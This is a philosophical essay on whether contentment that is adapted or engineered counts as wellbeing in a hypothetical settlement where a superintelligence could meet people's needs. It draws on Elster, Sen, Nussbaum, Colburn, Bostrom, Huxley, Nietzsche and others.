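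Later generations might still miss being needed, for two reasons. First, the wish to be useful may be part of human nature rather than something people learn from living in an economy that needs them. Toddlers try to help with the sweeping long before they know what a job is. If the wish is innate, each new generation will have it, and the nurse's granddaughter will miss being needed even if she never has been. Second, children learn attitudes from their families. If the nurse tells her granddaughter every Sunday about the winter when the whole town depended on her ward, the granddaughter may come to share her disappointment.

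The granddaughter would also lack the first generation's relief. The nurse remembers unpaid rent and a friend who died of cancer at fifty, and can still be grateful that nobody in the settlement has to fear either. Her granddaughter would take this for granted. Because she would feel neither the relief nor the loss that her grandmother's generation felt, her satisfaction would depend much more on whether the clinic, the race and the people around her were any good. She might also see no point in a clinic, since she never knew a time when only nurses could help.

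Chan and colleagues expect norms about work to change slowly, particularly if AI replaces some people's jobs well before others'. Long lives could slow the change further. Attitudes have often shifted because the people who held the old ones died, and almost nobody in the settlement dies. A nurse who was fifty when the superintelligence arrived could still be telling new arrivals three hundred years later what it was like when people needed her.

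## Deciding whether adapted or engineered satisfaction counts

Suppose that after a few centuries even the old nurses stop talking about being needed, and a survey finds nearly everyone in the settlement content. The founders might take this as proof that their plan worked. A critic could reply that the settlers have only learned to want what they can get, so their answers are weak evidence about whether their lives are good.

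### The fox and the grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour and stops wanting them. The social theorist Jon Elster used the story in *Sour grapes* (1982) to explain adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to what is available. He was criticizing the kind of utilitarianism that judges a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. On that view, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he thought he couldn't have them, so his indifference is a poor reason for keeping them from him.

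The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum found the same problem among people in real deprivation. Sen's *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) cites a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. In it, 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health, although widows were an especially deprived group. Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes severely malnourished women in southern India. Their village had no reliable clean water, and they apparently felt no anger about it until a government programme taught them they could expect better.

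Elster's account of adaptive preferences concerns only how a preference forms and doesn't refer to any objective standard of wellbeing, as LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* points out. Sen and Nussbaum also care about what people lack, so on their view a widow's bad health is bad for her however she came to accept it.

The settlers have good food, clean water and schools, so their contentment doesn't hide the kind of deprivation in Sen's and Nussbaum's examples. But they aren't needed, at least for anything the superintelligence could do. Everyone agrees that malnutrition is bad for people, but they disagree about whether being unnecessary is, so those examples can't settle the question.

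Adjusting to circumstances can also be sensible. A man too short for professional basketball who takes up rowing hasn't necessarily fooled himself. The Stoics of ancient Greece and Rome recommended training one's desires to fit the world. Few writers think adaptive preferences should count for nothing, according to Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*.

### Whether people would endorse what they want

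Elster distinguished the fox's change of heart about the grapes from what he called character planning, in which people know their limits and deliberately shape their wants to fit. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, tries to explain why only the fox's change is a problem. The reason can't be that the fox changed his mind unconsciously, because people form most of their preferences that way, including the desire to eat.

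Colburn answers that the fox's preference has a covert explanation, one that works only while it stays hidden. He borrows the example of a cinema that flashes single-frame adverts for ice cream during a film. Viewers think they want ice cream because it tastes good. If they learn about the adverts, they may find that they have other reasons to want it, or they may reject the desire. Either way, the adverts no longer fully explain a preference they sincerely hold. Similarly, the fox can't go on sincerely saying that the grapes are sour if he knows he says so only because he can't reach them.

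This suggests testing the settlers' preferences by telling them what the alternatives are and how they came to want what they want, then asking whether they still endorse those preferences. The preferences of Nussbaum's villagers failed this test, since the villagers stopped accepting their situation once they knew more.

The nurse's granddaughter, who was born in the settlement and now works at the clinic, could take the same test. She would need to know what life is like where the superintelligence does everything people ask, preferably because she has lived there for a while. She would also need to know why the founders reserved the clinic's work for people and how her lessons taught her to admire its staff.

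Her love of the boat race would probably pass. She enjoys sailing, and learning that the founders wanted her to enjoy it wouldn't spoil it. Her pride in the clinic is less likely to pass. If she says that people cured by a machine never learn patience, but would send her own daughter to the machine, she sounds like the fox. If she instead says she knows that some patients stay ill so that people like her can treat them, and still thinks the arrangement is worth it, her preference would pass, whether or not her patients agreed.

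The test has a weakness, because the standards people use to endorse their preferences may also be adaptations. Colburn discusses the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife who doesn't want to wash the dishes but wishes she were obedient enough to want to. If she suppresses her reluctance, she will endorse the result, but only because her upbringing taught her to value obedience. Colburn therefore requires that her reflection also be free of covert influence.

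A superintelligence could get around even this requirement by designing the settlement's schools so that every pupil would approve of them after learning exactly how they worked. The influence wouldn't be covert, because it would still work on pupils who knew about it. Colburn calls the absence of covert influence a necessary condition for independence but leaves open whether it is enough. Here it doesn't seem to be. The pupils' approval would be more convincing evidence of independence if some pupils withheld it, or if the settlers had designed the schools themselves.

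### The need to be needed as an adaptation

The settlers could apply the same test to us. Most people today have to work, and many believe life without work would be empty. Someone who can't afford to retire for another twenty years has an obvious motive to think leisure is overrated. Some of the 67% of Americans who said people need jobs to have purpose and dignity may have dismissed leisure because they couldn't have it, as the fox did with the grapes.

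In his 1930 essay "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren", the economist John Maynard Keynes similarly suggested that evolution had shaped people's deepest instincts for solving the problem of survival, and that people would struggle once they had solved it. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* quotes his warning that "we have been trained too long to strive and not to enjoy". If the need to be useful comes from scarcity, people might be better off without that need once scarcity ends.

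The *Book Review* on the blog Bayesian Investor says that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, and presents this as a stronger reply to the worry than Bostrom's main arguments. It also suggests that some critics of utopia may belong to an elite that succeeds under present conditions and fears losing its position. For example, a surgeon may find it harder than a warehouse worker to imagine a good life in which nobody needs her.

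But every preference has causes, and showing where one came from doesn't show that people should give it up. Parental love probably evolved because infants die without care. If a superintelligence could keep every infant safe, that love would no longer serve its evolutionary function, but few parents would want to lose it. The wish to be useful might be like this, or it might be more like a taste for sugar, which some people would be glad to lose.

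A surgeon today could learn all about the origins of her wish to be needed and still endorse it, while the granddaughter could learn all about her upbringing and be glad she had no such wish. If both passed the test, we couldn't use it to decide which of them had the better life.

### Changing feelings directly

So far the settlers have adapted by living in a certain way. Bostrom also considers what he calls a plastic utopia, which Cuthbertson describes as a world where people can change anything, including their bodies and mental states. Instead of waiting thirty years to get used to feeling useless, a settler there could ask the superintelligence to replace the feeling overnight with a strong sense of purpose.

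The *Book Review* on Astral Codex Ten points out that drugs and mystical visions already give some people what they call the most meaningful experiences of their lives. A plastic utopia could presumably provide such experiences more safely and reliably. If so, its people need not feel bored or purposeless. The remaining worry is that their feelings might be, in the review's words, "objectively wrong and contemptible".

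Yudkowsky's option of creating new minds that aren't bothered by being overshadowed wouldn't require altering anyone who already exists. One reader of *Amputation of Destiny* suggested making the new minds care little about status, so that each existing person could be the most impressive member of some community. This might please everyone involved, but creating people partly to serve as an audience is uncomfortable. In Douglas Adams's *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* (1980), a cow bred to want to be eaten recommends parts of its own body to the diners in all sincerity, and one of them is horrified.

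However, nobody chooses the emotional make-up they are born with, and ours has caused a lot of misery. If future parents could have a child who would never feel useless, they might wonder why they should have one who would. One possible answer is that people sometimes learn something true from the feeling. Similarly, someone who can't feel guilty suffers less but also fails to notice when he has hurt somebody.

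If a superintelligence can change people's feelings directly, that is a serious problem for the case for reserved activities. Suppose the only aim is for the clinic's staff to feel satisfied and purposeful. Under abstention, achieving this leaves 100 patients a year ill. The superintelligence could instead cure all 500 patients and give the staff the same feelings directly, which would also be more reliable because clinic work is sometimes boring.

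Reserved activities would then be unnecessary for satisfaction, except for people who refused to have their minds altered. If they refused because they feared something might go wrong, a trustworthy superintelligence could reassure them. But if they refused because they wanted to be useful and not just feel useful, they must think that meaning is more than a feeling. Whether reserved activities still have a point in a plastic utopia depends mostly on whether they are right.

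The endorsement test can't answer this. Bostrom discusses Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), who has altered his own mind so that he loves carving wooden legs for furniture. He is still delighted after carving well over a hundred thousand. Peer knows why he loves the work and arranged it himself, so he is a character planner and not a fox. Bostrom argues that Peer has got rid of the feeling of boredom, but his life is still boring. If that is a fault in Peer's life, it doesn't come from deception.

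Gradual changes raise a further difficulty. A settler might ask the superintelligence to remove her boredom, a year later her envy, and then her wish to be needed. She might approve of each change both before and after it, yet the last might have appalled her when she asked for the first. On Clearer Thinking, Bostrom compared utopias to plastic surgery, where removing a wart is an improvement but a long series of supposed improvements can end badly. Cuthbertson quotes a line from *Deep Utopia* in which Bostrom writes that we should ask about the best trajectory instead of the best state. That seems wise, but the settler would still need some way to judge a trajectory other than asking the person she had become.

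### Three verdicts on one contented person

Philosophers usually divide theories of wellbeing into three kinds, and the same life can count as better under one kind than under another. Suppose the granddaughter is now forty. She has close friends, sails well, and feels every morning that her work matters. But the clinic now has a full backstop, so her work doesn't affect whether her patients recover.

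Hedonists think a life goes well for someone to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. They would say the granddaughter's life is going very well. They wouldn't care whether she was born content, talked herself into it like the fox, or had the superintelligence adjust her brain. They might object to the adjustment if it made her worse at noticing danger, but they wouldn't think it made her happiness less valuable. The usual objection to this view is Nozick's experience machine.

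Desire theorists think a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. If the granddaughter wants to practise a difficult craft in good company, she is doing well. If she wants her patients to recover because of her, she isn't getting what she wants, even if the superintelligence makes her feel needed. But the superintelligence could remove that desire, and it is hard to explain what she would lose using a simple desire theory. Many desire theorists therefore count only the desires a person would have if she were well informed, which is close to the endorsement test and has the same weakness.

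Objective-list theorists think some things, typically including knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. The granddaughter has friends, knows a lot about rashes, and may have achieved something difficult on the water. If making a real difference to others is also on the list, her life lacks something good, however content she is. A critic can ask how something could be good for her if she would feel no worse without it and doesn't want it even after careful thought. Objective-list theorists can answer that Nussbaum's villagers needed clean water before they knew to want it.

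Nussbaum has her own list, though it sets out what a just society owes its members and isn't a complete theory of wellbeing. Its ten entries include health, emotions, relationships with others, play, and control over one's environment, which covers political participation and work in which people recognize one another as equals. Being needed isn't an entry. The settlers would do very well on health and play, and their work might even qualify as work among equals. They would do worst on political control, for the reasons Pettit and Sparrow give.

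The three theories also disagree about what the founders should have done. A hedonist should probably close the clinic as soon as the superintelligence can alter feelings safely. A desire theorist should ask the settlers and their patients what they want. An objective-list theorist might keep the clinic open even if it made the staff no happier, but only if she believed the staff's contribution was worth more than the health of the patients who stayed ill.

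### Contented people in Huxley and Nietzsche

The best-known fictional argument against engineered contentment is Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932). Its rulers grow people in bottles, divide them into castes, and teach them in their sleep to like their place in society. A drug called soma removes any unhappiness that remains. *Utopic Nightmares*, an essay on LessWrong, notes that this world seems perfect to most people living in it, though readers can see that something is wrong.

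Huxley's rulers also reserve work for people. Mustapha Mond, one of the World Controllers, says they could easily cut the lower castes' working day to three or four hours, but when they tried this throughout Ireland, the workers became restless and took more soma. The rulers could also make all their food in factories, but they keep a third of the population on the land because farming takes longer. They refuse to use many labour-saving inventions. Mond says this is all for the workers' own good.

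This looks a lot like the settlement, though the settlers know why their clinic exists and can argue about it. Huxley's lower castes were designed to be too stupid to do either. His cleverer citizens know about their conditioning and don't mind it. When a young woman says she is glad not to be an Epsilon, the lowest caste, her companion answers that if she were one, her conditioning would have made her just as glad of it. Knowing how her preferences formed doesn't free her from them, because the conditioning also shaped how she thinks about it.

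Readers may dislike Huxley's world for reasons that don't apply to every engineered utopia. Its people have shallow friendships, no families and hardly any art or science. A hedonist could object that Huxley made the comparison unfair by making their pleasures so trivial. John, an outsider who grew up on a reservation and read Shakespeare, demands the right to be unhappy. Mond replies that this includes the right to disease, hunger and constant fear. John accepts all of them, but someone else might reasonably want Shakespeare without the suffering.

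Friedrich Nietzsche had attacked comfortable people half a century earlier. In *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* (1883), the prophet Zarathustra warns a crowd about the "last man", who has no great ambitions and avoids anything strenuous or dangerous. The last men claim to have invented happiness. They still work, because it entertains them, but make sure it never tires them. Zarathustra expects his listeners to be disgusted, but they shout that they want to become last men.

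The boat race might protect the settlers from this charge, as long as they exert themselves. If everyone got a medal so that nobody's pride was hurt, the charge would fit them better. But Nietzsche's contempt for the last men isn't an argument that their lives are bad for them. He was more interested in whether humanity would produce anything great. Someone can find a neighbour's life small and timid without having any reason to think that the neighbour would be better off living more boldly.

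A plastic utopia could also produce people unlike the last man. If feelings were adjustable, the superintelligence could give people more ambition instead of less. They might desperately want to write symphonies, and the symphonies might be superb. Nietzsche might have admired them more than the last men, even though a machine had given them their ambition and could have written better symphonies.

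### Whether pleasure and beauty could outweigh lost purpose

Bostrom accepts that life after superintelligence might have less purpose. But he told Clearer Thinking that ending present suffering might by itself be reason enough to want such a life. He also thinks people dismiss pleasure too quickly. It is intellectually uninteresting, he says, but it might be the most important single thing. He would combine it with richer experience, and notes that some traditional ideas of heaven consist of contemplating a perfectly good God.

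He expects that some people who look down on pleasure would change their minds if they could sample the pleasures advanced technology might offer. They probably would, but that would be weak evidence that they had been wrong. A person who tries heroin may also decide that nothing else matters, and we don't usually trust that judgment. A pleasure strong enough to change people's values might also make them worse judges of whether those values needed changing.

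Finer appreciation may avoid this problem, because people already learn it without losing their judgment. A woman who studies music for ten years hears things in a string quartet that she used to miss. According to the Astral Codex Ten review, Bostrom's utopians could gain the sensitivity of a great critic, or of a being far beyond any critic. They could enjoy art even if nobody depended on them. Many scholars already spend their lives this way, and nobody calls those lives meaningless.

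Bostrom suggests that if people ever ran out of interesting art, they could slightly change their standards of interestingness so that they noticed ever finer differences. They would then enjoy whatever art was left because their standards had changed to fit it. That would matter to someone who thinks art has to deserve her attention, though it might not matter to someone who only wants to enjoy herself. Bostrom also gives the example of a cup of tea, which may be as good on a person's two-hundredth birthday as it was a century earlier. Enjoying the tea requires no change of standards, though few people would say tea gives their lives a purpose.

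The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that purpose would disappear. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), he argues that advanced AIs able to copy themselves would compete for resources, because the lineages that reproduced fastest would keep expanding, while the energy within reach would be finite even if they spread through space at nearly the speed of light. Someone who wanted to turn a mountain into candy, for example, would have to compete with ten thousand other superintelligences that had different plans for it. The competition might be friendly and might reward kindness or artistic taste, but life would still contain difficult and important things to strive for. He thinks a future without such competition would be unstable, since a single fast-growing lineage could restart it.

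This might save the superintelligences from boredom, but it would do little for the granddaughter. She couldn't help much in a contest between minds that far surpass her, and she might lose the coast she lives on. It also wouldn't be very reassuring if people had a purpose because utopia failed. Still, if Schwitzgebel's argument is right, minds engineered to be content with very little might not last, since they would tend to lose out to minds that wanted more.

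Hammerton makes a more basic objection. He says Bostrom suggests that pleasure and beauty could compensate for lost meaning but doesn't explain how to weigh these goods against one another. The weighting can determine which life is better. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a life today scores 5 for pleasure and 6 for meaning, while a life in utopia scores 9 and 2. If pleasure and meaning count equally, both lives total 11. If meaning counts double, today's life scores higher, 17 to 13.

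If we add the scores for pleasure and meaning, enough extra pleasure can always make up for a loss of meaning. But someone might think that pleasure is worth little outside a meaningful life, and then it would make more sense to multiply the scores. Today's life would then score 30 and the utopian one 18. A utopian life with no meaning would score zero, however pleasant it was.

Bostrom could reply that the 2 is too low. Hammerton reports that on Bostrom's own theory, a meaningful life needs an encompassing purpose beyond the person's everyday concerns. Someone can have such a purpose by producing something valuable, but also by virtuously loving what is good. A person in utopia might do the latter better than we can, because she would have more time and a better mind. Hammerton finds the theory plausible but objects that Bostrom doesn't systematically defend it against its rivals. If the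 theory is correct, the granddaughter could close the clinic, keep the boat, and lose much less meaning than Yudkowsky fears. If Metz is right that a meaningful life has to produce value, she would lose a great deal of meaning, though she might still feel wonderful about the change.
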